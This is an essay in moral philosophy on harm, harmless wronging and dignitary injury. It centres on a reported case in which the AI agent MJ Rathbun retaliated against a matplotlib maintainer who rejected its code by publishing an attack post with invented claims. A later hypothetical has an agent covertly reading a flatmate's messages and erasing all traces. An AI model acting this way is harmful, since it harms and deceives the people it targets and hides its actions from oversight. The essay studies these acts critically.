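# Can an AI Agent Wrong Someone Who Feels No Distress from Its Actions?

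## What does it mean to wrong someone who is not upset?

In moral philosophy, to wrong a person is to breach a duty owed to that person in particular, which gives them a complaint of their own. Victims of lies, insults and theft are usually upset, and their hurt or anger is often the first sign that something went wrong. But philosophers and lawyers have long discussed victims who feel nothing, either because they never find out or because they find out and do not much care. AI agents have added new examples by attacking, deceiving and impersonating real people, some of whom were not bothered. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that takes actions, such as posting or sending messages, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it, and its developer is the company or group that trains the model.

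### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

One well-documented case dates from February 2026. Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. Anyone may propose a change to its code. Poor contributions written with AI had begun to overwhelm the maintainers, and they had adopted a rule that a human who understands the change must vouch for any new code.

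On 10 February, according to the saved copy in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed replacing one function for stacking arrays of numbers with another that ran 24% to 36% faster in benchmarks. The change was small. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an AI agent running on OpenClaw, free software that was then about two weeks old. People use OpenClaw to set up agents on their own computers and let them act freely on the internet.

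Shambaugh closed the proposal. He had written up the task as an exercise for newcomers, and he explains in the second part of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he spent longer describing and benchmarking it than he would have needed to make the change. He wanted to teach people and thought the effort was wasted on an agent. The maintainers later decided that the gain in speed was too fragile and varied too much between machines, so they would have rejected the code on its merits anyway.

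In *Two Hours of War*, the agent (Rathbun, 2026) described what it did next. It searched Shambaugh's past contributions and found that the project had accepted his 25% speed improvement but refused the agent's 36% improvement. It then wrote what it called a scathing blog post, published it and linked to it from the closed proposal. The agent listed these steps under the heading "Counterattack" and noted that it had created a permanent public record. Its list of lessons included that research can serve as a weapon. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the agent's comment to Shambaugh in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The comment told Shambaugh to judge the code, not the coder, and said that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib.

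The attack ran to about 1,100 words and had Shambaugh's full name in its title. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), the first of four posts about the incident on his blog, The Shamblog, quotes it at length. The agent alleged that he had refused the code out of insecurity, because he felt threatened by a machine that could do his work, and that he was protecting a "little fiefdom". It accused him of hypocrisy, prejudice and discrimination. By Shambaugh's account, it also presented invented details as fact and used personal information from elsewhere on the web to argue that he was better than this. The agent later posted an apology but left the attack online. Its operator eventually came forward anonymously, with what Shambaugh called a half-hearted apology, and the agent then became inactive on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code.

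### Did a person order it?

The strongest evidence that software did most of the work is a log of the account's activity, which Shambaugh analysed in the third instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, longer than anyone could type. The attack appeared 8 hours in. The log doesn't rule out a short human instruction at the critical moment, and Shambaugh conceded in an interview with Weiss, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that someone could have been steering the agent part of the time.

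The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up, in a statement that Shambaugh quoted in the fourth instalment of The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described a kind of social experiment in which the agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. By the operator's account, most of the messages sent to the agent were five to ten words long, and they often told it to answer comments without asking first. The operator also released the text file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions to champion free speech, not to back down when right and not to be an asshole. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the file was, with none of the elaborate trickery that people normally use to get a model past its safety training.

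Other details support the same conclusion. The agent published posts of about a thousand words back to back, researching more broadly and writing faster than any human could have by hand, and the posts contained obviously invented facts. The operator's own statement, by contrast, had spelling mistakes, wandered, and used a different type of apostrophe.

However, the operator is anonymous, may have made up the personality file, and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody also launched a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story began to spread, so people could have profited from the drama, although Shambaugh suspected opportunists with no link to the operator. Willison thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but said it would also be very easy to prompt one to do it.

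Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without instruction, review or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. In the first case, he left open whether the operator or the agent had written the combative lines in the personality file, since OpenClaw agents can edit their own files. These are one person's estimates, and although Shambaugh is well informed, he was also the person the post attacked. The operator has any logs that could settle the question.

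The differences between these scenarios matter a lot for deciding whom to blame, but less for Shambaugh's situation, because in all of them the same claims about him appeared with his full name on the same public page.

### Little hurt, but not indifference

Shambaugh wrote the day after the attack, "I can handle a blog post." He found the sight of angry young AI agents funny, almost endearing, but two sentences later he called terror the appropriate emotional response.

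He was amused on his own account but terrified of what such agents could do to other people, such as those with an affair to hide or those whose families might receive a false accusation with a fabricated picture attached. In the interview with Weiss a month later, he said the attack "didn't bother me personally" and that he had never been afraid, because he knew that no unhinged person stood behind the rant. He was bothered by the knock-on effects and by the chance that somebody might read the post and come away with the wrong opinion. He credited his role with giving him a thick skin, though he said all this in public and his private feelings may have been more mixed. Still, going by the record, the attack caused him little personal hurt, and he objected to it anyway.

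Distress is suffering that a person feels, such as hurt, fear or humiliation. A person may feel none because they do not know what happened, or because they know and it does not upset them. Shambaugh knew what had happened, but he was a resilient target, meaning someone who suffers little or no distress from an action that would distress many others. The target of an agent's action is the person the agent directs it at. Anyone else the action affects is a third party, and in this case the third parties included the readers of the post and the people who rely on matplotlib.

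### Harm as a setback to interests

Harm is a different thing from distress, and the most influential account of it comes from the American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Harm and Self-Interest*. It fits into two lines:

- A harms B if A invades (that is, blocks or thwarts) one of B's interests.
- B has an interest in Y if B stands to gain or lose depending on what happens to Y.

On this account, an interest is a stake in something. Feinberg divided interests into welfare interests, which are stakes in things people need whatever their aims (health, enough money), and ulterior interests, which are stakes in a person's larger goals, such as raising a family or producing a book. A strong wish is not enough to create an interest. Most football fans who have not placed a bet have no real stake in their team's victory, however badly they want it. When the team loses, they are miserable but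 nobody has harmed them. Feinberg distinguished disappointment at a loss one has suffered from a "loss" that consists only of the disappointment, so a person can be distressed without having been harmed.

A person can also be wronged without being upset. Feinberg imagined a man in his prime, with many projects under way and no one close enough to mourn him, whom an unseen gunman shoots in the back of the head. The man dies instantly, feeling nothing and never knowing he was in danger, but the killer has violated his interest in staying alive. Feinberg admitted that death is an awkward case because it leaves no one behind to be in a harmed condition. Andrew Jason Cohen's *Harm* (2018) avoids this difficulty with an example in which Bob stops a colleague from getting an unexpected pay rise. The colleague keeps working at the old salary, unaware of being poorer than they would have been.

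Reputation fits the account easily. A volunteer whose standing depends on other people's trust has an interest in what strangers believe about him, and false beliefs about him can set back that interest whether or not he minds.

In a footnote that now bears on AI agents, Feinberg wrote that nature or bad luck can defeat an interest, but only human beings can *invade* one, whether their own or someone else's. An earthquake causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but none in the usual legal sense. By that wording, the attack on Shambaugh invaded his interests only if some human's conduct was behind it. In the wider sense, harm is any setback to a person's interests, whatever the cause, so we can ask how the attack affected him without settling whether a human was behind it.

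As Cohen recounts, Feinberg's later book *Harm to Others* (1984) distinguished harm as a setback to interests from harm as a synonym for wronging, in which "A harmed B" means much the same as "A treated B unjustly". Feinberg needed both senses for the harm principle, John Stuart Mill's doctrine that society may use force against a person only to prevent harm to others. For that purpose, he counted a setback as a harm only if it was also a wrong. This combined sense suits a theory of what the law may forbid, but it is less useful for thinking about a calm target, because asking whether the target was harmed then includes asking whether somebody wronged them. Using "harm" for any setback, rightful or wrongful, separates these two questions, which can have different answers.

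### Worse off than what?

To call something a setback is to compare, and the usual comparison is with what would otherwise have happened. Philosophers call this the counterfactual account of harm. In plain terms:

- An act harms a person if and only if it leaves that person worse off than they would have been without it.

Ben Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* (2025) defends this account against the philosopher Alastair Norcross. Eggleston and Norcross both reject a simpler test, which compares the person's condition before and after the act. If a doctor gives a dying patient the best available treatment, and the patient then suffers more than before but less than the illness alone would have made them suffer, this test wrongly implies that the doctor harmed the patient. The counterfactual account avoids this mistake because it compares the patient's suffering with what they would have suffered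 without the treatment.

The difficulty is deciding what "without it" means. Suppose a man with a violent temper chokes someone, and would otherwise have beaten her even more savagely. Compared with the nearest alternative, the choking left her better off. Norcross thinks this conclusion is absurd, and Eggleston agrees. An agent with a combative personality file raises the same puzzle. If MJ Rathbun had not published that particular post, it might well have published a nastier one, and no sensible account of harm should count the milder post as a benefit to Shambaugh.

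One could instead compare the outcome with a world in which the agent did nothing. Norcross objects to that as well, with a story about a passer-by who takes over a panel of a hundred buttons from a sadist. If she presses nothing, a victim suffers the worst possible agony. Button 99 makes the agony very slightly milder, and button 0 prevents it altogether. She presses 99. By this comparison she has helped the victim, which Norcross finds incredible because she could have prevented all of his agony. Eggleston disputes that verdict. Norcross himself proposes that whether an act harmed someone depends on which alternative the people discussing it have in mind. Eggleston replies that a speaker who has learned nothing new could then truthfully say that they were right yesterday to call an act harmful and that the act was not harmful.

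The natural comparison in Shambaugh's case is a world in which the agent accepted the refusal and did not write the post. By that comparison, the post created hours of work for him and made some strangers think less of him. But on the counterfactual account, as Eggleston and Norcross discuss it, all of an act's consequences count, and the attack also brought Shambaugh sympathy and a wide audience. If those benefits outweighed the damage, the agent harmed him in one respect but not overall, much like a parent who holds a struggling child still for a vaccination. Under Feinberg's formula, each interest is assessed separately, so the damage to his reputation still counts, whatever else he gained.

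Neither formula refers to feelings. Distress is one of the things that can make a person worse off, since most people have an interest in their peace of mind. Only someone who believes that experience alone can make a life go better or worse has reason to tie harm more closely to feeling. Even that person can accept that the missing pay rise harms the colleague, who goes without whatever pleasures the money would have bought.

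### What a calm reaction can conceal

Wronging someone means breaching a duty owed to that particular person, which neither account of harm requires. A driver who runs a red light on an empty road acts wrongly but wrongs no one in particular. People also often suffer setbacks without any breach of duty. Cohen borrows Feinberg's example of a person so frail that a sneeze could blow them over. If somebody sneezed, the frail person would suffer a real setback, but the sneezer would not have wronged them. Similarly, an attacker killed in self-defence loses their life but, on Cohen's view, has no claim that anyone should have stopped the defender.

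With distress, harm and wronging apart, the remark that a target "wasn't bothered" turns out to fit at least three situations.

One is a harm that nobody felt. Shambaugh imagined a future employer's HR department asking a chatbot to review his application. The chatbot would find the post and report that he is a prejudiced hypocrite. The employer would reject him, and he would never learn why. He has reported no such loss, and within a week or so he thought his reply had contained the damage for the time being. But about a quarter of the comments he had seen online sided with the agent, so the worry was plausible.

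Another possibility is a wrong without any harm. If no one except Shambaugh had ever opened the page, his reputation would be unchanged, and he might have lost no time over it and laughed. Somebody would still have set loose an AI agent that searched his history for material to use against him and published a page that named him and made false claims about his motives. Many people would say that he still has a complaint. A sceptic could fairly ask what the complaint is about, since he has lost nothing.

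It is also possible that nobody wronged Shambaugh. If the agent had published an accurate account of the refusal and argued that matplotlib's rule was a bad one, he might have found it tiresome, and some readers might have thought less of him. But no one would have breached a duty to him, because the maintainer of a public project has no right to be spared fair criticism. Parts of the real post come close to this. Shambaugh called the post defamatory on his blog in February, but in March he told Weiss that he did not consider it libellous, because the untrue parts were not seriously damaging and some of the damaging parts were technically true. He also said that this kind of protest is a good thing when people use it against injustice. The invented details and the agent's search through his personal information are harder to defend, so some passages of the post may have wronged him while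 others did not.

A maintainer who feels no distress could be in any of four positions:

| | Somebody wrongs the maintainer | Nobody wrongs the maintainer |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer suffers a harm | An agent's false post costs him a job, and he never learns why he did not get it. | A better programmer wins, fairly, a contract that he did not know he was about to receive. |
| The maintainer suffers no harm | An agent publishes lies about him on a page that no one else reads, and he laughs at them. (Whether this is a wrong is in dispute.) | An agent posts accurate criticism of his code, and neither his work nor his standing suffers. |

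## Can a person be wronged without being harmed?

Anyone who thinks Shambaugh would have had a complaint even if nobody else had read the post believes in harmless wronging, or wronging a person without setting back their interests. Philosophers have mostly debated it using simpler cases, such as an intruder who leaves no trace or someone who spies on another person and is never caught.

### Wrongs with and without a victim

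Feinberg used a similar phrase, "harmless wrongdoing", in a different debate. In *Some Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate* (1987), he discussed whether the criminal law may forbid immoral acts that cause no harm or offence to anyone who has not consented to them. The English judge Patrick Devlin thought it sometimes may, while liberals in Mill's tradition, including the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, thought it may not. Devlin pointed out that judges punish a wicked offender more severely than a less blameworthy one for the same crime, and that liberals approve of this. He argued that if wickedness counts in sentencing, it should also count in deciding what to forbid. Feinberg answered that an institution can have one aim and still need fair rules for pursuing it. For example, referees treat a deliberate foul in football as worse than an accidental one, even though the game does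 not exist to make its players virtuous.

Some acts can be wrong without harming or wronging anyone. Bowen and Goodrich (*In defense of no one*, 2025) imagine a woman, Alma, who can either use up resources or conserve them. Using them up makes life slightly better for a century and much worse several centuries later. But her choice also affects who will be born. The people who live in the depleted world would never have existed if she had conserved, and their lives are still worth living. Bowen and Goodrich think Alma acts impermissibly by using up the resources but wrongs no one, since nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

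Harmless wronging, by contrast, always has a victim, and victims have a special standing toward whoever wronged them. In Corey Katz's example, a person seriously injured by an erratic driver has standing to resent the driver, demand an apology and sue for compensation. Onlookers can disapprove, but the driver doesn't owe them an apology. The dispute over harmless wronging is about whether a person can have this standing when an act has left them no worse off.

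### The case against harmless wronging

A sceptic can argue in four steps:

1. Nothing is bad for a person unless it makes some difference to what that person experiences.
2. An act wrongs a person only if it is bad for them, because it goes against one of their interests.
3. The act in question makes no difference to anything the person experiences.
4. Therefore, the act does not wrong that person.

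Philosophers call the claim in step 1 the experience requirement. The philosopher David Owens named the claim in step 2 the injury hypothesis. Healey (2017) writes in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis* that Owens rejected this hypothesis but thought most philosophers accepted it.

The sceptic needs both the experience requirement and the injury hypothesis. Someone who rejects only the experience requirement can say that the victim was harmed without feeling it, and that this harm makes the act a wrong. Someone who rejects the injury hypothesis can say that the victim has a complaint without having been harmed. Only the second position allows for wronging without harm, though philosophers often use the same examples to defend both.

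### Betrayal behind one's back

The best-known attack on the experience requirement is in *Death*, where the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1970) spells out what follows from the saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. If the saying is true, it is no misfortune for a man to be betrayed by his friends, ridiculed behind his back, and despised by people who are polite to his face, as long as he does not suffer as a result. Nor does it injure him if his executor ignores his will, or if people come to believe after his death that his brother wrote all his books.

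On what Nagel called the natural view, which he held, discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is bad. The unhappiness seems reasonable, but it is reasonable only if there was already something bad to be unhappy about before the discovery. If betrayal were bad only because people suffer when they find out, it would be hard to see why they should mind finding out.

One reply is that the man's unhappiness at the discovery could make sense just because friends who have betrayed him once may well do so again, in ways he will feel. But suppose a widow finds letters in which her late husband mocked her for years to friends who are now dead too. Her pain still makes sense, even though none of them can hurt her again.

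A defender of the experience requirement can instead deny that such pain needs a reason. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* considers a woman who learns that somebody secretly took nude photographs of her and that a stranger in a remote country saw them before they were destroyed. The article treats her distress as a brute fact about human psychology, like nightmares after a horror film. It counts the distress as a real harm, even if it has no rational basis, but holds that the invasion of her privacy did her no practical harm. This position is consistent, but it implies that if the woman says the photographer did something terrible to her before she knew about it, she is describing only her state of mind.

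Nagel's other main example is an intelligent adult whom a brain injury reduces to the mental condition of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, yet most people would think that something awful has happened to him. Nagel concluded that good and bad fortune belong to a person with a history and possibilities, not just to the person's state at the moment. The example refutes the claim that a misfortune has to feel bad, but it doesn't refute the experience requirement. The injury made a great difference to the man's experience because it deprived him of all the richer experiences he would have had, even though he never feels the loss.

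The argument therefore depends mostly on the betrayal example, which critics have challenged. *Death does not harm the one who dies* rejects Nagel's comparison between betrayal and death, including a later version by the philosopher John Martin Fischer. But its central claim, that death leaves nobody to harm, does not count against the example of a living man with false friends.

Nagel argued that undiscovered betrayal is a misfortune for the person betrayed, which makes it an unfelt harm. A reader could accept this and still believe that every wrong harms the wronged person's interests, so his argument does not show that someone can be wronged without being harmed.

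### The nap and the "pure case"

In *Beyond the Harm Principle*, the philosopher Arthur Ripstein (2006) challenged the injury hypothesis with a case in which it is hard to find any misfortune. He imagines letting himself into your home while you are out, using burglary keys that do not damage the locks, and taking a nap in your bed. He brings a hairnet and lint-free, hypoallergenic pyjamas, leaves everything clean, and weighs too little to wear out the mattress. You are exactly as well off as if he had stayed away, but most people still think he has wronged you.

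Ripstein used the case to argue that liberals should replace the harm principle with a "sovereignty principle", named after Mill's remark that individuals are sovereign over their own bodies and minds. Under this principle, the nap is wrong because you had no say in who slept in your bed.

In *The Wrongness of Rape*, the legal philosophers Gardner and Shute (2000) give a graver example, which they call the "pure case". A man rapes a woman who is unconscious from drink or drugs. She is not injured, remembers nothing and never finds out. The rapist tells no one, and as he leaves the house he is killed by a bus that would have killed him anyway. Gardner and Shute define harm as a change for the worse in someone's prospects, so a competent dentist's drilling is painful but harmless. They argue that the rape is also harmless by this definition, yet plainly wrongs her.

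Gardner and Shute knew that rape normally does terrible harm and that a case without harm would be very unusual. They considered such a case central because it separates the wrong from its effects. Much of the suffering that rape causes, such as humiliation and loss of trust, depends on how the victim understands what the rapist did to her. Those reactions are rational only if the act was already wrong. If the reactions made it wrong, she would have had no reason to react, and her suffering would be a kind of irrationality. Gardner and Shute thought that calling it irrational would insult her further. The act must therefore be wrong whether or not she reacts to it.

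This is Nagel's argument with a different conclusion. Nagel inferred an earlier misfortune from the justified distress, while Gardner and Shute inferred an earlier wrong. The argument establishes only that the distress is about something, which is enough to trouble the sceptic but not to decide between the two conclusions. Gardner and Shute chose theirs because insisting that the unaware woman must be damaged somehow, merely because of what the man did, comes uncomfortably close to the old idea of the "fallen woman". They explained the wrong as an injury to her dignity, because the rapist treats a person as a thing to be used.

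Some critics doubt that the pure case is harmless. According to an abstract in Oxford University's research archive, Gardner and Shute relied on an outdated idea of trauma and failed to distinguish the judgements people form after a rape from the nervous system's response to a threatening event, which involves no deliberation. Gardner and Shute partly anticipated this objection in a footnote, conceding that psychiatric injury might be a borderline case. They could stipulate that the woman's body has no such response. But the objection is a good reason to be wary of calling any real assault harmless because the victim does not remember it.

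Gardner and Shute's "pure burglary" example involves property and avoids this problem. An estate agent uses his keys to enter a house while the owner is on holiday. He takes some old clothes from the attic and gives them to a charity shop. The owner has long forgotten the clothes, has no use for them and never misses them. Gardner and Shute held that the estate agent has still violated the owner's property right. Because the owner has no personal stake in the clothes, they based the right on the public benefit of a system in which people decide what happens to their own things.

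### The perfect voyeur

In *The Voyeur's Motel*, the journalist Gay Talese told the story of Gerald Foos, a motel owner in the Denver area who purportedly spent decades secretly watching his guests' intimate lives. Foos used the sceptic's argument to defend himself, insisting that this was "harmless" because the guests were unaware of it (Boonin 2017). But unless the injury hypothesis is true, he could have wronged them even if he was right that he did not harm them.

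Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Tony Doyle's *Privacy and perfect voyeurism* (2009) argues that there is nothing wrong with covert watching or listening that nobody ever discovers or makes public. Doyle examines three attempts to show otherwise and finds that they all fail. He also thinks that voyeurism can do grave harm when it does come to light, and that the law should then punish it severely. A voyeur can hardly treat Doyle's conclusion as permission to watch, because he cannot know whether he will be discovered later.

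Doyle admits that it is hard to shake the feeling that perfect voyeurism is wrong. Rule consequentialists can explain this feeling. They hold that an act is wrong if it breaks a rule whose general acceptance would do the most good. Spying usually leads to harm, and nearly every spy expects to get away with it, so a rule that allowed spying whenever nobody would find out would stop very few people. The best rule forbids all spying, and the perfect voyeur breaks that rule even though he happens to do no harm.

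This explains why the voyeur acts wrongly, but it may not give the guest in room 6 a complaint that the rest of the public doesn't have. The philosopher Mark Nelson argued more generally that utilitarians can recognise offences against total happiness but never against an individual victim. A blog post, *Wronging for Utilitarians* (2015), replies that Nelson wrongly assumes that only the total can matter to a utilitarian. If each person's well-being matters separately, an act that damages someone's well-being can be an offence against that person. But this reply does little to show that the guest was wronged, because the guest's well-being has not suffered.

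Rule consequentialists can give a better answer, which the pure burglary suggests. If a system that gives each person rights of their own does the most good, the guest has a right against the voyeur and a personal complaint when he violates it, even though the public benefit explains why the right exists.

Rule consequentialists face a harder problem with the order of explanation. Much of the harm that justifies a rule against voyeurism is the distress of people who find out and the fear of people who think it might happen to them. But if they are distressed because spying already wrongs them, the rule cannot be what makes it a wrong. Gardner and Shute thought that preventing fear and further rapes justifies a legal ban that covers even the pure case, but they denied that this is what makes the rape wrong. Rule consequentialists can avoid the problem by treating the distress as a brute fact,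 as *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law* does, but this works only for people who can accept that description of the distress.

### Do all wrongs have to injure an interest?

There are good reasons to accept the injury hypothesis. Setting someone on fire wrongs them largely because it harms them, and a theory of wronging that left out people's interests would look arbitrary. Philosophers who want to keep the link between wronging and harm can respond to the nap example in four main ways.

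Defenders of the injury hypothesis can look for an interest that the sleeper did set back. Healey mentions that people may have an interest in controlling what happens to their bodies and property, whether or not losing control has any further effect on their lives. If so, the nap would be a small harm, and the injury hypothesis would still hold. Healey is sympathetic to this idea in many cases, including sexual relationships, but he suspects that people are sure the nap is a wrong without needing to find an interest that it damaged.

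Owens proposed something more unusual, a "normative interest" in certain acts counting as wrongs. For example, you have an interest in the use of your bed without your consent counting as a wrong to you. If your society has a property convention that serves this interest, someone who sleeps there without your consent wrongs you.

Healey objects that Owens's theory explains very little. Suppose Sally says that a man would wrong somebody on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because that person has an interest in his not singing. We would want to know how the singing could make that person's life go worse. Healey argues that Owens owes us the same explanation. The theory also implies, as Owens accepts, that rape, apart from the harm it causes, is a wrong only where a social convention makes it one. Healey finds this hard to believe, because the central wrong of rape does not seem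 to depend on convention.

Joseph Raz defined harm differently, in a way that makes harmless wronging impossible. On his definition, you harm people whenever you fail in a duty to them, because you leave them worse off than they *should* be. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, defends a definition of this type but accepts that judgements about harm can then no longer explain what duties we have, because we need to know the duties before we can identify the harms. The sleeper would count as harming you, but only because we had already decided that he had a duty to you to stay out.

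Healey prefers to drop the injury hypothesis and keep the interests. He draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Rahul Kumar developed this idea in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003), arguing that these principles settle what people may legitimately expect of one another, both in how they act and in what they take into account. In Kumar's version, wronging someone means failing to meet those expectations. Whether a person was wronged depends on how the wrongdoer regulated their conduct towards them, not on the person's condition afterwards.

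Your interests in privacy and in running your own life give you good reason to reject a principle that would let strangers use your bed whenever they liked. Strangers therefore have a duty to keep out, and you may expect them to do so. Ripstein's sleeper breaches that duty and violates that expectation, which is enough to wrong you even if your privacy and independence are no worse for his visit.

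A sceptic can still ask why the expectation should matter on the one afternoon when breaking it costs nothing. The best answer, I think it is fair to say on Healey's behalf,

 is that people don't want a rule under which strangers decide for themselves when a visit would be harmless. They want the decision to be their own, and the sleeper took it from the owner however careful he was. Someone who shares Doyle's view of voyeurism may not be moved by this, since it assumes that having the decision matters even when nothing else depends on it.

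Kumar's approach also affects which acts have victims. Under it, the people in Alma's depleted world might have a complaint against her, even though they owe their existence to her choice. Bowen and Goodrich acknowledge that contractualists have made such proposals but reply that they face their own objections and will not persuade anyone not already drawn to contractualism.

### An agent that reads private messages

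Suppose Tom shares a laptop with his flatmate Priya, who has stayed signed in to her messages. Tom wonders whether she is planning to move out, so he tells an AI agent to search her messages and report anything about it. The agent reads two years of private conversations and reports that it found nothing. It then marks the messages as unread, deletes its notes and erases every other trace of the search. Tom never sees any of the messages, does nothing differently and tells no one, and Priya never finds out.

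This fits the definition of spying in *The virtuous spy* (Allen, 2022), which is secretly monitoring or investigating someone's beliefs, intentions or actions, especially as revealed in confidential communications. Allen adds that spying need not involve lies or special equipment. Since Tom gave the order, he may have wronged Priya, whether or not an AI agent can wrong anyone.

A sceptic who accepts both the experience requirement and the injury hypothesis must say that Tom has not wronged Priya. Nagel's argument suggests that she has suffered a misfortune, much like the man whose friends betray him but are polite to his face. A rule consequentialist would say that Tom has broken a good rule, and that Priya has a complaint of her own if the rule gives her a right. On Kumar's view, Tom has wronged her even if she has suffered no misfortune.

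To reach the verdict that Tom wronged Priya without harming her, one has to accept the following:

- Tom owed it to Priya not to search her messages without her permission.
- He could breach that duty without setting back any of her interests.
- The duty covers a search by software, even if no human reads the messages.
- Priya had not given permission.

The duty is easy to defend. People need to be able to talk in confidence, and hardly anyone would accept a principle that let flatmates search their messages whenever they expected to get away with it. The nap and the pure case are the main reasons to accept that, contrary to the injury hypothesis, a breach needs no setback. Anyone who thinks that losing control of one's messages is itself a harm will also conclude that Tom wronged Priya, but not that he did so without harming her.

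The claim about software is the most open to doubt. Spam filters scan enormous numbers of private messages, and few people feel wronged by this. But a filter works for the person whose messages it scans, usually with their consent, while Tom's agent was investigating Priya for somebody else. Tom also learned something about her plans from her private conversations, if only that she had not mentioned moving out. The verdict would be less secure if he had asked the agent to tidy up the laptop and it had read her messages along the way without reporting anything to him. No human would then have learned anything about her, so her complaint would have to be about the reading itself or about Tom's carelessness in giving the agent so much access.

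Priya might laugh if she heard about the search, but not minding it is different from having allowed it, and Tom did not ask her. Janis David Schaab defends a theory that a person's rights rest on desires that belong to their kind, and that these rights can hold even when they do not serve that person's well-being. On this theory, Priya could have a right to keep her messages private even if privacy did not benefit her.

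Deleting the traces makes it less likely that anyone will use the search against Priya, but it doesn't make up for the lack of her permission. It also makes it harder for her to learn that Tom may owe her an apology. In practice, Tom could seldom be certain that every trace was gone, because many agents send the text they read to a model on a company's servers. He would then also have exposed Priya to a risk of harm, which may give her a separate reason to complain.

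## What is a dignitary harm, and must the person feel it?

A dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing as someone owed respect, rather than to their body, property or mood. Gardner and Shute held that the man in their pure case injures the woman's dignity even though she never finds out. Most of the philosophers discussed below think such an injury depends on how one person treated another, so a resilient target could still suffer one. But they disagree about which treatment qualifies, and the attack on Shambaugh counts as a dignitary harm on some of their accounts and probably not on others.

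### A sound reason to feel humiliated

Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, argued in *The Decent Society* (1996) that a society is decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. By humiliation he meant treatment that gives a person a sound reason to consider their self-respect injured. He cared less about whether poor people, for example, feel humiliated than about whether they have a sound reason to. Lukes (1997), in *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity*, explains how the feeling can occur without the reason, and vice versa. Some people claim humiliation out of paranoia or as a tactic, while others, like Jews in the Diaspora, have had subtle ways of avoiding the feeling.

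Margalit recognised three kinds of humiliating treatment: treating someone as a beast, a machine or a subhuman; taking away their basic control over their own life; and rejecting them from the human family. Lukes objects that these tests settle only the easy cases. Surgeons, for example, rightly treat patients rather like machines. When people dispute what a gesture or symbol means, somebody still has to decide whose interpretation is sound. Margalit partly answered this by presuming that vulnerable minorities are right about gestures directed at them. That presumption doesn't cover a target who belongs to no such minority and says the gesture didn't bother him.

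Statman's *Humiliation, dignity and self-respect* argues the opposite, that humiliation requires a real threat to the victim's self-respect or a real fall in it. Statman finds accounts based on human dignity too "philosophical" and too detached from psychological reality. Ordinary speech partly supports this view, since it would be odd to say that a man who laughed at an insult was humiliated. But "humiliation" can mean either a painful state or treatment that would justify feeling it, and Margalit was writing about the treatment.

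### Acts that deny a person's worth

The American philosopher Jean Hampton began with the Kantian idea that to wrong people is to disrespect their worth. She added that acts have meanings, which social rules determine in much the same way as they determine the meanings of words. Gero (2010), in *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation*, reconstructs how, on an account like hers, a wrong can become a "moral injury":

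1. Someone intentionally violates a claim that the victim has against them.
2. By doing so, they contradict the claim, acting as though the victim did not have it.
3. Contradicting the claim denies the worth that gives the victim the claim in the first place.
4. The denial can make the victim appear to have less worth, and this appearance can injure the victim morally.

For Hampton, the injury is damage to other people's acknowledgement of the victim's worth. Anyone who knows the social rules can judge whether an act conveys that the victim is worth less, regardless of how the victim feels. But the injury might require an audience, because an act can only appear to lower someone's worth if somebody notices it. A page of insults that nobody opens is therefore a hard case for Hampton.

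The legal theorists Elizabeth Anderson and Richard Pildes hold that an act wrongs a person if it expresses an inappropriate attitude about that person's value, whether or not it does any damage. Gero uses their idea to explain how a failed attempt can still be a wrong. In April 1963, Martin Luther King led demonstrations in Birmingham, Alabama, without the parade permit that a city ordinance required. If the ordinance was unconstitutional, the city tried but failed to give King a duty to get a permit, because it had no power to do so. Gero argues that the city wronged King anyway, because it acted as though he lacked the constitution's protection.

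In her 2008 book *When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued that it is wrong to draw distinctions between people when doing so demeans them. According to the review *Deborah Hellman, When Is Discrimination Wrong?*, demeaning someone requires both expressing that the person has lesser worth and having power over that person. A clerk who tells the managing director that people like her don't belong in business insults her but doesn't demean her, because he has no power over her. If she said the same to him, her position would make the remark demeaning.

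Hellman holds that an act's meaning depends on who performs it, the context and the words used. The speaker's intentions and the target's feelings don't settle that meaning, so a person can be demeaned and not care. An act may also wrong someone in other ways. *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination* (Hellman 2020) discusses the philosopher Sophia Moreau's view that discrimination can subordinate people unfairly, infringe their freedom to deliberate about their own lives, or deny them access to basic goods. Someone who feels no distress can suffer any of these.

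### The authority to make claims

Much of the confusion about respect comes from using one word for two attitudes, which the philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or achievements. People earn it and can lose it. Recognition respect means giving proper weight to the fact that someone is a person, and we owe it to everybody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003) opens with everyday examples of both, such as losing respect for people we admired when they turn out to have serious flaws, and coming to believe that all people are worthy of respect.

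In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), Darwall explained recognition respect as acknowledging another person's authority to make claims on us. If you are standing on someone's foot, their pain is a reason to move, but their demand that you get off gives you another reason, because they have the authority to make it. You would still have the second reason if their foot were numb.

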